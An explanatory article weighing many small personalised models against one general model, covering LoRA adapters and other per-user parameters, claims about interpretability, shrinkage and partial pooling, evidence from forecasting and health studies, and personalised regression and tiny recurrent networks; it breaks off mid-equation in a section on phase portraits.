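# Many small personalised models or one large general model: interpretability, accuracy and maintenance

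## What is being compared, and why people want many small models

In machine learning, personalisation means fitting all or part of a model to one person. An operator serving many people can train one general model on many people's data and use it unchanged for everyone. Or it can maintain a collection of personal models, each with some or all of its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) specific to one person.

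A speech recognition service with 10,000 users could run one general model or 10,000 personal ones. With the general model, a user who has a strong accent, a cheap microphone or a speech disorder gets whatever accuracy it reaches on speech like theirs. A personal model can adapt to one user's voice, but only from the few recordings that person has supplied, and the operator has to store, update and check all 10,000 models.

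Public speech data already exist at about this scale. Katkov and Liotta (2026), in *Understanding Personalization Gains in Whisper ASR*, used 9,139 groups of recordings from the crowd-sourced collection Common Voice, each group under one anonymous contributor's label. They compared OpenAI's general recogniser Whisper, unmodified, with Whisper plus one small addition trained on several groups together, and Whisper plus a separate addition for each group. They did not build a complete model for every speaker because they consider this usually impractical. They note that even the small additions require collecting audio, storing extra parameters and picking the right addition when somebody speaks, and risk making recognition worse for people whom the general model already served well.

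Sometimes a personalised model has only one user. *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (2026) describes a speech recogniser for European Portuguese. The paper's first author, a researcher with a speech disorder, customised and evaluated it on one consumer-grade machine without sending any data to outside servers.

Most designs fall between one shared model and thousands of unrelated ones. They differ in how much one person's model draws on other people's data, which statisticians call pooling, and in what the operator keeps for each person.

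### What the operator keeps for each person

With separate models, the operator stores a complete set of parameters for each person. That may be a handful of coefficients for a simple statistical model, but for a large language model it is impractical for most purposes. One copy of GPT-3, OpenAI's model with 175 billion parameters, takes 350 GB, and a hundred copies would take about 35 TB (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021, *LoRA*).

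A shared base model with personal adapters needs far fewer resources. The base model is a large pretrained network whose weights stay frozen, and the adapter is a small set of extra weights trained on one person's data. In *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*, Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) gave each user an adapter on top of Llama-2-7B, a Meta model with about seven billion parameters, and called the method OPPU. Adapters also suit other kinds of model. In *Personalized Korean Lipreading as Visual Speech Recognition* (2026), the adapter is a 44 MB file that the operator detaches for other speakers, so it doesn't affect them.

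Other designs shrink the personal part further. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Retrieval*, learn a prefix for each user, a block of about 32,000 numbers that goes in front of the query as though it were a few extra words. Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026), in *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, use only eight numbers per person. Their system, LINEUP, relies mostly on 151 MB of shared components, and the eight numbers set how strongly a few shared corrections apply. These counts slightly understate what is stored for each person, because they cover only fitted parameters. Both systems also use the person's history when a query comes in, so the operator has to keep that history or some digest of it.

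A steering vector is another way to personalise a model without touching its weights. At each layer a language model represents the text as long lists of numbers, its activations. The operator adds a direction to them:

h′ = h + γΔ

where h is the activation, Δ the direction and γ the strength of the push. Du, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FleetPilot*, find the direction by running an old query and its recorded answer through the model twice, once with context relevant to the user and once with irrelevant context, and taking the difference between the activations. They keep a pair of directions for each past interaction, and for a new query they combine the pairs whose interactions resemble it most. Storage therefore grows with the person's history. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) keeps a more compact state: running statistics for each category of preference, which the system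 updates when, for instance, the user rejects or ignores a suggestion. LINEUP's eight-number code is close kin to these. It too adds a vector to the activations, but one that can point only along eight shared directions in each layer.

Finally, the operator can leave the model alone and put the person's history, or a summary of it, into the prompt. The operator then stores text rather than fitted parameters, and the model is still a general one by the definition above. The text can take little storage. In *SPRInG* (2026), which combines an adapter with retrieval from the person's history, the adapter takes about 6.2 MB per user and the history about 0.3 MB. However, Du and colleagues point out that longer prompts delay the start of each answer and repeatedly expose raw personal records to the service.

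| Design | Kept for each person | For 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Complete copy of GPT-3 (Hu and colleagues) | 175 billion parameters, 350 GB | 3,500 TB |
| Adapter on Llama-2-7B (Tan and colleagues) | 4.19 million parameters, 8.39 MB | 84 GB |
| Learned prefix (Cao and colleagues) | about 32,000 numbers, 64 KB | 0.64 GB |
| Eight-number code (Sui and colleagues) | 8 numbers, 16 bytes | 160 KB, plus 151 MB shared |
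| History for retrieval (*SPRInG*) | about 0.3 MB | 3 GB |

The last column is plain multiplication and excludes the base model. The prefix and the code also need the person's history, which is not included in their rows.

Some designs fall between these categories. A hypernetwork, a network that outputs another network's weights, can generate an adapter from the user's profile and history when a query arrives. The operator can then discard the adapter after use instead of storing one for each user. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) lists another design, in which a model contains several specialised modules and learns which to use for each user and context.

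### How a LoRA adapter works

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is the commonest kind of adapter. A neural network consists largely of weight matrices. A matrix W with d rows and k columns turns an input x of k numbers into an output Wx of d numbers. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every entry of W. LoRA leaves W frozen and learns a change to it, made of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is much smaller than d or k. For an input x, the output becomes Wx + BAx. A reduces the k input numbers to r numbers, and B turns those into a change along r directions in the output. Hu and colleagues start B at zero so that training begins from exactly the base model. They also multiply BA by a constant.

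In Llama-2-7B the matrix that computes the "queries" of an attention layer has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16,777,216 weights. At rank 8, the setting that Tan and colleagues used, B and A together have

8 × 4,096 + 8 × 4,096 = 65,536

weights, about 0.4 per cent as many. Tan and colleagues adapt two matrices per layer, and the model has 32 layers, so a whole personal adapter has 64 × 65,536 = 4,194,304 parameters. That is the 4.19 million in the table, and at two bytes each it comes to 8.39 MB.

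To switch from one person to another, the operator subtracts BA from W and adds the next person's B′A′. Hu and colleagues were thinking more of tasks than of people, but the same arithmetic applies to people. With rank 4 on GPT-3, the part stored for each adapted model shrinks from 350 GB to 35 MB. A hundred adapted models then take about 354 GB, including the shared base model, instead of 35 TB.

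### Three claims about what is easier to read

In this comparison, interpretability means how well a person can tell what a model computes, and predict what it will do, by inspecting it. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes two tests that fit this definition. A model is simulatable if a person given the input and parameters could work through every calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. A linear model with 50,000 word counts as inputs might be decomposable but not simulatable.

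Steering means changing a model's behaviour in a chosen way while leaving the rest of its behaviour unchanged. An operator can do this by adding a steering vector, editing a coefficient, retraining an adapter or rewriting a prompt. Steering does not require much interpretability. For example, an operator can find a steering vector that makes answers shorter without knowing how the later layers use it.

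People who say small personal models are easier to understand may mean that a model is easier to understand when it has few parameters, that it is easier to understand when it has a narrow task, or that a small change to a large model is easier to understand than the whole model. People often conflate these claims, but evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Brenden Lake, a computational cognitive scientist at New York University, said, "I'd rather try to understand a million parameters than a billion parameters." *When It Comes to AI Models, Bigger Isn't Always Better*, the Scientific American article that quotes him, adds that tracing cause and effect is easier in smaller models but often still difficult. Lake was talking about small models in general, not personal ones. Both sizes he mentions are far too large to pass Lipton's test of simulatability, since at one multiplication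 a second, a single pass through a million parameters takes eleven and a half days and a pass through a billion takes almost 32 years. His remark makes more sense if it is about experiments, because a researcher can alter the parts of a smaller network one by one and see what happens.

A model with a simple form can still be hard to understand. Lipton argues that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not inherently interpretable, because a large enough one can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Even a single coefficient can be misleading, because its sign may depend on what else the model includes. For example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. A collection of models is harder to understand than any one of them. A user trying to understand their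 own adapter has 4.19 million parameters to consider, but an operator responsible for 10,000 adapters has 42 billion, about six times as many as the base model has.

A narrow job helps because people have to predict the model's behaviour in fewer situations. Eva Portelance, a linguist at the Mila institute in Quebec, told Scientific American that the breadth of a large model's training data can hide its limits and make it seem to understand things it does not. But a personal model is not necessarily narrow. The magazine's example of a modest job is a chatbot in a smart fridge, which needs food terms and lists but no computer code, and which could be the same for every household. A personal assistant may have only one user and still have to write letters, summarise papers and book trains. Du and colleagues note that one user's preferences vary with the query, the domain and the form of the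 output. Similarly, a speech recogniser for one person handles a single voice but still has to cover the whole language.

The claim about small changes is the relevant one for adapters, since an adapted language model still runs all seven billion of its base parameters. The argument is that if the 4.19 million new parameters account for the difference from the base model, the base parameters don't have to be explained again for every user. It is sometimes possible to locate that difference. *Personalized Korean Lipreading as Visual Speech Recognition* trained adapters on different parts of the network for twelve speakers. An adapter on the visual encoder alone matched the full adapter, while one on the language decoder alone gave little improvement, so the adaptation mostly captured how each speaker looks and articulates. This result is informative about the change, but it falls well short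 of describing what the adapter computes. The adapter's update, BA, acts on the base model's activations, and someone who cannot read those activations cannot say what the adapter does with them.

Much of what a personal adapter contains is also shared with other users' adapters. Sui and colleagues looked for directions common to one group of users' adapters and tested them on adapters trained for other users. On four tasks from LaMP, a benchmark of personalised language tasks such as tagging films, 32 directions out of 4,096 captured between 54 and 68 per cent of the change, measured by its squared size. Random directions captured less than 1 per cent. Anyone who wants to learn about a user from their adapter would have to remove the shared part first.

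### Control, privacy and the value of one person's skills

Many people want personal models for reasons other than interpretability. In *Small, personalized language models as a meaningful step*, the machine-learning researcher Colin Raffel first worries about companies automating labour and collecting the money that used to go to workers. He also objects to how much control users give up to the providers of large models. Providers withdraw versions that people rely on, and users generally cannot see the models' reasoning traces or how the systems manage context and incorporate feedback. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own machine, would give users more control and visibility.

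Raffel concedes that this alone would not stop an employer from replacing a worker. So he proposes user-specific models, such as a "Colin model" that could reproduce his voice and writing quirks and captured his tastes well. Ideally, such a model would raise each person's value, because working with that person would be the only way to access it. This depends on each person having sole possession of their model, and Raffel says that someone would have to find ways to prevent theft. The argument would also fail if employers could demand a copy as a condition of the job.

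Interpretability is not part of this argument. Raffel wants to see how a system operates, which is possible even if nobody understands its weights. He also uses "small" for much larger models than Lake does. His example of a model that runs at useful speed on a laptop has 35 billion parameters, 35,000 times Lake's one million.

Tan and colleagues also give ownership and privacy as motives. A user with a personal adapter can plug it into a base model without giving a central service a history of their behaviour. Tan and colleagues add that this holds only for the plain version of their method. The versions that also retrieve the user's history or use a written profile did better on average, but they expose that data to the central model.

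Like Raffel, the essayist Gwern Branwen has proposed personal models, and a company called Workshop Labs set out to build them. Run by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, it was a public benefit corporation meant to keep people integral to the economy by helping them teach their skills to private AI systems they control. It later joined the AI company Thinking Machines. Drago and Laine write that the mission of building AI compatible with human freedoms continues there, but Raffel is not sure whether anyone is still working on the personal models.

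## What it costs to split data between people

A model trained on one person's data has far fewer examples to learn from than a general model trained on everyone's. If 1,000 people contribute 50 examples each, a general model can train on all 50,000, while a separate personal model can train on only 50. Estimates from 50 examples are noisier, and the noise can reduce accuracy more than ignoring how people differ would.

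### Estimating one number per person

In the simplest case, each person has one parameter. Suppose an operator wants to know each user's usual stress level and asks for ratings by phone. A user's true long-run average is θ, and these averages have mean μ and variance t² across users. Each user gives n ratings, each of which differs from θ by random noise with variance s².

The operator can make a separate estimate for each user by averaging that user's ratings. This estimate is right on average, but noise in the ratings gives it an expected squared error of s²/n. Alternatively, the operator can ignore individual ratings and give every user the shared value μ. This removes the noise, but the estimate is off by the distance between θ and μ for each user, so the expected squared error is t².

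Partial pooling mixes the two:

estimate = w × (own mean) + (1 − w) × μ

The error of this mixture is w times the noise in the user's own mean, plus (1 − w) times the gap between μ and θ. The noise is unrelated to the gap, so their product averages to zero and

expected squared error = w²s²/n + (1 − w)²t²

At the best w the derivative of this expression is zero, which means that ws²/n = (1 − w)t². Hence

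w = t² / (t² + s²/n)

and putting this back into the formula gives an expected squared error of

t²(s²/n) / (t² + s²/n)

Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls each user's estimate towards the population mean. The weight w on a user's own ratings rises from near 0 to near 1 as users differ more from one another or as that user gives more ratings.

With t² = 1 and s² = 16, the expected squared errors are:

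| Ratings per user | Separate estimates | One shared estimate | Partial pooling | Weight w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 16 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

With four ratings each, separate estimates have four times the error of giving everybody the same number, even though the users differ. The two methods have equal error at 16 ratings, where s²/n equals t², and separate estimates are more accurate only with more ratings than that. Partial pooling has less error than both in every row. Its advantage over the better of the two is largest when they tie, where it halves the error, and no values of s², t² and n would give a reduction of more than half.

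These formulas assume that the operator knows s², t² and μ. In practice it has to estimate them from the ratings, which adds little error when there are many users. With 1,000 users and four ratings each, using the mean of all ratings in place of μ raises the error of the shared estimate from 1 to about 1.003. With ten users, the operator could easily get t², and therefore the weight, badly wrong.

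The formulas also assume that users are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the ratings the operator has no reason to expect one user's average to be higher than another's. If the operator knows that some users work night shifts and that night-shift workers report more stress, it should shrink those users' estimates towards their own group's mean. Shrinkage can still help without exchangeability. The statistician Charles Stein showed in the 1950s that when three or more averages are estimated at once, with bell-shaped noise of known variance, a suitable form of shrinkage lowers the total expected squared error whatever the true averages are.

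Partial pooling can reduce total error but increase it for unusual users. For a user whose true average is a distance d from μ, partial pooling has an expected squared error of w²s²/n + (1 − w)²d², while a separate estimate has an expected squared error of s²/n regardless of d. With four ratings, partial pooling is worse for users more than 2.45 standard deviations from the mean, or about 1.4 per cent of users if their averages follow a bell curve. With 64 ratings, it is worse for those more than 1.5 standard deviations away, or about 13 per cent. In speech recognition, partial pooling could be worse for someone with a rare speech disorder.

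Personal adapters also partially pool data across people. A LoRA adapter initially leaves the base model unchanged, so after a little training on a few examples, the adapted model is still close to the one that other people's data produced. No simple formula gives the right amount of shrinkage toward the base model, so the operator has to find it by trying different settings. Distillation, which trains a simple personal model to imitate a pooled one, also uses other people's data.

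### Why differences between people do not settle the matter

The same trade-off applies to models with several coefficients. *Inference for Forecasting Accuracy* (Kutta, Schumann and Dette, 2025) analyses linear regressions for N individuals with T observations each. The forecasting error from noisy estimates is roughly proportional to 1/T for separate regressions and to 1/(NT) for one pooled regression. If people's coefficients differ, the pooled regression is also biased, and adding more people does not remove the bias.

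Economists often decide whether to pool data by testing whether everyone's coefficients are equal. Kutta and colleagues point out that with many individuals, these tests detect even minor differences and so discourage pooling where it would help in practice. They propose instead a confidence interval for the difference in forecasting error between pooled and separate models. On this view, separate models are justified only when people differ enough, and there is enough data on each person, for them to predict better.

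*Forecasting with panel data* (Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann, 2024) compared several ways of forecasting house prices in 362 US metropolitan areas. Separate regressions for each area had the highest error of all the methods in more than half the areas. Pooled regressions had an average squared error 8 per cent lower than separate ones, although separate regressions were more accurate when the predictors were close to their usual values. Empirical Bayes, a form of partial pooling that uses the data to decide how far to pull each area's estimates towards the average, beat separate regressions in over 90 per cent of areas.

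Complete pooling did less well on the 187 categories of consumer prices in the same study. Separate forecasts were the worst for 44 per cent of the categories and pooled forecasts for 40 per cent. Empirical Bayes beat separate forecasts for 98 per cent and was never the worst. These data describe cities and prices rather than people, but the result matches the table above in that partial pooling is the safest choice when you don't know in advance how much the units differ.

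### When one model can tell people apart

So far the shared estimate has been the same for everybody, but a general model that receives a person's history as input can respond differently to each person. Montero-Manso and Hyndman (2020), in *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series*, worked out what this means for forecasting many series, such as the sales of every product in a shop. They call a method local if it fits a separate function to each series, like personal models with no pooling, and global if it fits one function to all of them, like a general model.

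They first prove that, for any finite set of series, however different, some global method can reproduce the forecasts of any local method. A local method is a fixed recipe that takes the past of one series and returns a forecast. If all the pasts differ, a single function can map each one to the local method's forecast, as a lookup table would. If two pasts are identical, the local method makes the same forecast for both, so the function needs only one output for that input.

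This proves that a suitable function exists, but training might not find it. The function must also take the whole past as input. If it takes only the latest few values, it gives the same output for two series that share those values but differ earlier, so a global model may need more past values than the local models it replaces.

The result does not hold for regression in general. Ice-cream sales and umbrella sales depend on temperature in different ways, so no single function of temperature can predict both. Personal models often face this kind of problem. Two users may type the same request and want different answers, and a general model can satisfy both only if its input also contains something that distinguishes them, such as their past messages.

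Montero-Manso and Hyndman's second result is about overfitting, or how much worse a model may do on new data than on the data used to fit it. Suppose there are K independent series with N effectively independent observations each, and errors lie between 0 and 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average error on new data exceeds the average error on the old data by less than

√[(log C + log(2/δ)) / (2NK)]

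where C counts the ways in which the method could have fitted the whole set. For a global method, C is the number of functions it can choose from. For a local method the choices multiply, so three candidate functions per series give 3ᴷ combinations. As a result, log C grows in proportion to K and cancels the K in the denominator. Adding series tightens the bound for a global method of fixed complexity but hardly changes it for a local one.

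For example, take 1,000 series with 50 effective observations each and δ = 0.05. If a local method chooses one of 1,000 functions for each series, the bound is about 0.26. If a global method chooses one of a million functions for all the series, the bound is about 0.013. A global model can therefore be much more complex than any one local model and still overfit less. However, these are worst-case bounds on averages over all the series, and a tighter bound does not guarantee a smaller error. Montero-Manso and Hyndman note that for a single series, the local method has the better bound if both methods choose from the same functions.

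Their experiments mostly favoured global models. On 617 monthly series from the M1 forecasting competition, a global linear model predicted each value from the previous 25. With 25 parameters, it beat standard local methods, which are fitted to each series separately. One of those methods needed about 1,600 parameters for the whole set. When global linear models used enough past values, they also beat the local methods on nearly every other collection, including the hourly electricity use of 370 customers. The local methods fitted past data more closely but lost more accuracy on new data, which is consistent with overfitting.

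As with adapters, the collection is harder to check than any one model in it. The 617 forecasts depend on about 1,600 numbers, whereas the global model has 25.

Plain global models did worse on the most varied collection, all 100,000 series from the M4 competition, which were measured at intervals from hourly to yearly. The score was MASE, the average absolute error divided by that of a naive forecast, so lower is better. The best local method scored 0.762, a global neural network 0.815 and a global linear model 0.928. Adding the measurement interval and other features of each series as inputs improved the network's score to 0.760, about level with the best local method.

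They also split each collection at random into ten groups and fitted one linear model to each group, which helped on most of the collections. The gain came from the added flexibility, because a single linear model had been too simple for the data. It cannot have come from putting similar series together, since the groups were random.

Later results are more mixed. *Intermittent time series forecasting* (2026) used demand data in which many periods have no sales. Global networks were better at forecasting how high demand might go, which matters to a shop deciding how much to stock. On a scaled squared error, though, local methods beat one of the two selected global networks on three of five data sets. For electricity load, *Globalization for Scalable Short-term Load Forecasting* (2025) found that a global model alone beat local ones when the series were similar. For series that differ more,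 it recommends handling the differences explicitly, for instance by clustering.

### Personal and pooled predictions in health research

Personal models are harder to train on health data, because one person may supply only a few weeks of records and few examples of the event to be predicted. *Supervised machine learning to predict smoking lapses from Ecological Momentary Assessments* compared personal and group models for each participant. The study surveyed people 16 times a day during the first ten days of an attempt to stop smoking, and used the data to predict lapses. Only 15 of the 38 participants had enough lapses and lapse-free moments for a personal model.

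The measure was AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen lapse than to a randomly chosen moment without one. Guessing scores 0.5. The personal model had the higher AUC for 8 of the 15 people (53 per cent) and gave no benefit for the other 7. With so few people, the true share could be anywhere from about 30 to 75 per cent. The median AUCs were further apart, at 0.855 for personal models and 0.639 for the group model on people it had not seen before, but they are not directly comparable. The group figure covers 25 people, at least ten of whom had no personal model. The personal figure uses whichever algorithm did best for each person, which probably inflates it.

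Leppin, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Optimising supervised machine learning algorithms predicting cigarette cravings and lapses*, used the same data to try a form of partial pooling, training models on other participants' records plus some of the test person's own. Adding 30 per cent of the person's records raised the median F1-score for lapses from 0.286 to 0.542. (F1 combines the share of lapses that the model predicts with the share of its lapse predictions that are correct.) The median AUC for lapses rose from 0.655 to 0.694, which they do not count as an improvement, and the median AUC for cravings fell from 0.650 to 0.614. The extra records may have helped the model learn how often a person lapses, but not when.

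Predicting mood gave a similar result. Phanord, Ruzic and colleagues (2026), in *Digital phenotyping of affect and stress in emerging adults*, used phone sensors to predict the daily ratings of 24 students for up to a year. For happiness, on a scale from 0 to 100, the typical error was 22.7 with a pooled model, 20.3 when the pooled model also received the student's identity, and 18.8 with separate models. A model that received only the identity, with no sensor data, did about as well as the pooled model with identity. Most of what the pooled model with identity had learned was therefore each student's usual mood, a single number per person as in the shrinkage example. The separate models were also unreliable, and within the held-out portions of the data they did worse than a constant forecast at the mean.

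*Using Natural Language Processing to Track Negative Emotions in the Daily Lives* also found that how personal models compare with pooled ones depends on the measure. Personal models of adolescents' emotions had lower errors than pooled ones but explained a similarly small share of the variation, between 6 and 10 per cent on average.

Some studies found a clearer advantage for personal models. *Personalized mood prediction from patterns of behavior collected with smartphones* tested 143 people. Personal models significantly predicted at least one aspect of future mood for 79 per cent of them, compared with 59 and 66 per cent for two versions of a pooled model. *Development of personalized machine learning models for predicting panic attacks* (Kairamkonda, Cherian and colleagues, 2026) used data from rings that tracked the sleep, activity and heart rate of 39 students. On a scale where chance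 is 1, personal models scored 1.17 and the pooled model scored 0.99.

That result is fragile. The difference between the two was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047) with logistic regression, the main method, and was not significant with three other algorithms. The models for eight students scored 2.26 as a group, and those for the other 31 scored 1.09. Kairamkonda and colleagues chose the eight by their test results, so an operator could not use this split to predict who would benefit.

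The amount of data per person explains some of the disagreement. In the 2019 study *Using Machine Learning to Derive Just-In-Time and Personalized Predictors of Stress*, pooled models did better on average after short training periods, while personal models generally did better for people with more than 50 days of valid data. The simple formula predicts this crossover, but where it happens depends on how noisy the data are and how much people differ.

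Hang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Improving Forecasts of Suicide Attempts for Patients with Little Data* that one model for all patients forecast poorly. Separate models for each patient did better but overfitted when a patient had little data. Even fitting models to random groups of patients improved on the single model, and using more groups improved forecasts further, much as random splitting had helped in Montero-Manso and Hyndman's experiments. Hang and colleagues take these results as evidence of real individual patterns, but not as a measure of how well the forecasts would work in practice. They had selected patients who had already had suicide-related events, and they did not separate training and test data by time.

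The smoking and panic comparisons also leave out many of the people for whom personal models would be hardest to build. The smoking comparison left out 23 of the 38 smokers because they had too few events of one kind or the other. The panic study excluded 148 of the 187 students who had reported an attack and had enough ring data, mostly because their training or test records contained only one of the two outcomes. An operator would still have to serve these people, and could offer them only a general or partially pooled model.

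## Reading a simple model fitted to one person

The best argument for the interpretability of small personal models is that a relation that looks complicated across a population may be simple for each person in it. If so, a collection of simple personal models can fit data that no single simple model can, and the operator gets readable models without losing accuracy.

Suppose that evening exercise goes with more sleep for some people and less for others:

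group A: sleep = 420 + 20x

group B: sleep = 420 − 20x

Here x is hours of exercise and sleep is in minutes. If the groups are the same size and exercise equally, the best single line through everyone's data is flat at 420 minutes, which is wrong for everyone who exercises. If three-quarters of the people belong to group A, the line has a slope of 0.75 × 20 − 0.25 × 20 = 10 minutes per hour, which fits neither group. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) calls an average like this a phantom population. It also describes Simpson's paradox, in which the pooled trend is the reverse of the trend within each group. For instance, everyone could sleep more when they exercise more, while the pooled line slopes down because poor sleepers exercise most.

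If each person has a separate line, the slope is the change in that person's sleep that goes with an extra hour of exercise. A general model can do equally well if it includes the person's group as an input. With g = 1 for group A and g = −1 for group B, the formula sleep = 420 + 20gx fits everyone. But if people respond differently to ten habits rather than one, a general formula may have to be very complicated, while each personal model still has only eleven coefficients.

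### One coefficient vector for every sample

Lengerich, Aragam and Xing (2019), in *Learning Sample-Specific Models with Low-Rank Personalized Regression*, take this idea to its limit by fitting a separate linear model to every sample. A sample is a single observation, such as one county in an election or one share price on one date. An ordinary linear model predicts the outcome Y from p predictors X using one coefficient vector θ. In personalised regression, each sample i has its own:

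Yᵢ = Xᵢ · θᵢ + noise

Without further constraints, the data cannot determine these coefficients, because each sample gives one equation for p unknowns. If Xᵢ = (1, 2) and Yᵢ = 5, then the coefficients (5, 0), (1, 2) and (−1, 3) all fit exactly. Their interpretations differ, since the second predictor has no effect under (5, 0) and the first predictor lowers the outcome under (−1, 3).

The low-rank constraint makes every coefficient vector a mixture of a few shared patterns:

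θᵢ = QᵀZᵢ

The matrix Q contains q patterns, each with p coefficients, and Zᵢ contains sample i's weight on each pattern. With 3,000 counties, 100 predictors and q = 2, there are 2 × (3,000 + 100) = 6,200 numbers to estimate instead of 300,000. LINEUP's eight-number code for each user is based on a similar idea.

A second constraint uses covariates U, which are facts about a sample that are not among the predictors, such as a county's demographics. Samples with similar covariates should get similar coefficients, but nobody knows in advance which similarities matter. The method therefore learns a distance between samples:

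ρ(Uᵢ, Uⱼ) = φ₁d₁ + φ₂d₂ + … + φₖdₖ

Each d is the difference between two samples on one covariate, such as age or income, and each φ is a weight of zero or more. For pairs of samples whose codes Z are already close, training adds a penalty proportional to

(ρ(Uᵢ, Uⱼ) − ‖Zᵢ − Zⱼ‖²)²

This is zero when the distance between the covariates equals the squared distance between the codes. The weights φ are readable too. A large weight on income would mean that counties with different incomes tend to have different coefficients.

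Training starts every sample with the coefficients of one population model, then adjusts Z, Q and φ together to reduce the prediction error and the penalties. The steps get smaller as a sample's coefficients move further from their starting values. For linear regression, Lengerich and colleagues prove that the average coefficient vector stays close to that of the population model. The method is therefore a kind of partial pooling, in which similar samples have the most influence on each other's coefficients.

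To predict the outcome for a new sample, the method averages the coefficients of the three training samples nearest to it in the learned distance, so a new county's coefficients come entirely from other counties.

### What the county models can and cannot show

For the 2012 US presidential election, the predictors were the candidates' policy positions, the outcome was each county's vote, and the covariates came from the 2010 census. The candidates held the same positions everywhere, so the predictors were identical for every county. A model that used only these predictors would forecast the same result everywhere unless its coefficients varied by county.

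Lengerich and colleagues compared their method with four others on this and two other data sets. A mixture of regressions fits a few models and assigns samples to them. A varying-coefficient model makes the coefficients a smooth function of the covariates. R² is the share of variation that a model explains; it is zero for a constant forecast at the mean and negative for anything worse. The results on test data were:

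| Method | Share prices (R²) | Skin cancer (AUC) | County votes (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One population model | 0.01 | 0.794 | 0.00 |
| Mixture of regressions | 0.74 | 0.876 | −0.56 |
| Varying coefficients | 0.06 | 0.430 | 0.00 |
| Neural network, five hidden layers | −0.02 | 0.901 | 0.00 |
| Personalised regression | 0.86 | 0.923 | 0.45 |

Two of these wins are less impressive than they look. On county votes, the neural network did no better than a constant forecast, so either it learned nothing useful from the demographics or it wasn't given them. An ordinary regression of votes on demographics would have been a stronger comparison. On share prices, the task was to predict a price two weeks ahead. Simply repeating the latest price usually does well at that, but none of the four competing methods did this.

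The skin cancer comparison is fairer, because the rival methods received all the features. The task was to tell malignant from benign tissue using 2,734 chemical measurements per sample. Lengerich and colleagues fitted the models to samples from nine patients and tested them on samples from eight others. Personalised regression scored slightly higher than the neural network, so the simple models did at least as well here, but eight patients are too few to conclude much from the difference. The fitted models clustered by patient, but for some patients they differed considerably between samples. Lengerich and colleagues suggest this may be because one tumour can contain several cell lines. If so, a single simple model per patient would have missed differences within a tumour.

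The county coefficients are harder to interpret because each county has a code of two numbers, and its vote determines only one combination of them. The rest comes from the census data, through the distance penalty. Two counties with the same vote and different demographics would therefore tend to get different codes even if their voters cared about the same things. Lackawanna and Allegheny counties in Pennsylvania voted similarly but got very different codes. Lengerich and colleagues suggest that their residents may have voted for different reasons, but that does not follow from the data.

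Simulations are a better test of whether the coefficients are right, because the researcher knows the true values. With 2,500 samples and five predictors, personalised regression had 21 per cent less error in its coefficients than a population model that gave every sample the same coefficients, but with 500 samples and 25 predictors it had only 5 per cent less. Most of the error remained in both cases, so the method was still some way from recovering each sample's true coefficients.

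The same simulations show that explaining a model after the fact can be misleading. With 2,500 samples, the neural network predicted nearly as well as personalised regression, with an R² of 0.88 against 0.90. But when Lengerich and colleagues explained the network in a common way, by approximating it near each sample with a linear model, the coefficient error was about four times that of personalised regression.

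### Networks with one to four units

Some behaviour depends on a person's or animal's history, so fixed coefficients for today's inputs are not enough to model it. *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (Ji-An, Benna and Mattar, 2025) fitted very small networks to the choices of individual animals and people.

In the simplest of their tasks, reversal learning, a monkey repeatedly chooses between two options. One yields a reward 70 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent, and these rates later swap without warning. In a harder task for rats and mice, each choice usually leads to one of two places but sometimes to the other, and the places differ in how often they yield a reward. In the hardest animal task, the usual destination of each choice also changes from time to time.

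After each trial, a recurrent network updates its internal state by combining the old state with the latest choice and its result. It then uses the new state to compute the probability of each option. The state has one number per unit, so a one-unit network has to summarise the animal's whole history in a single number. Networks with one or two units carry forward only one or two numbers, but they have about 40 to 80 parameters, compared with 2 to 10 in a classical psychological model.

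Ji-An and colleagues compared the networks with more than 30 classical models. Many of these are reinforcement-learning models, in which the animal keeps a value Q for each option and moves it towards each new result:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

where r is 1 for a reward and 0 for none, and α is the learning rate. Others are Bayesian. In these, the animal keeps a probability that a given option is currently the better one, and updates it with knowledge of how the task works.

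Because the networks have more parameters, they could fit past choices better just by memorising them. Ji-An and colleagues guarded against this with nested cross-validation. They cut each animal's record into blocks of about 150 trials, divided the blocks into ten folds and set one fold aside for testing. They used eight of the other nine to fit the weights and the remaining one to choose settings such as when to stop training, and repeated this until each of the nine had been used to choose settings. The best of the nine resulting models then predicted the test fold, whose trials had not influenced it. They repeated the whole procedure with each of the ten folds as the test fold.

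A network with a given number of units predicted the animals' choices better than every classical model that tracked the same number of quantities, though Ji-An and colleagues note that the improvement was sometimes modest. The best networks had two units in the monkeys' reversal task and four in the hardest animal task. Larger networks were no better, so the usual reason for accepting a large network, that it predicts more accurately, did not apply.

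### How to read a phase portrait

A one-unit network is simple enough to draw. Ji-An and colleagues express the animal's current preference as

L = log(P(left) / P(right))

When L is 0 the animal is indifferent, and when L is 2 it chooses left about 88 per cent of the time. A phase portrait plots L on the horizontal axis and ΔL, the change in preference from one trial to the next, on the vertical axis. For reversal learning, the portrait has a separate curve for each combination of choice and result: left rewarded, left unrewarded, right rewarded and right unrewarded.

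Suppose that the curve for "left rewarded" is the straight line

ΔL = 0.2 × (2 − L)

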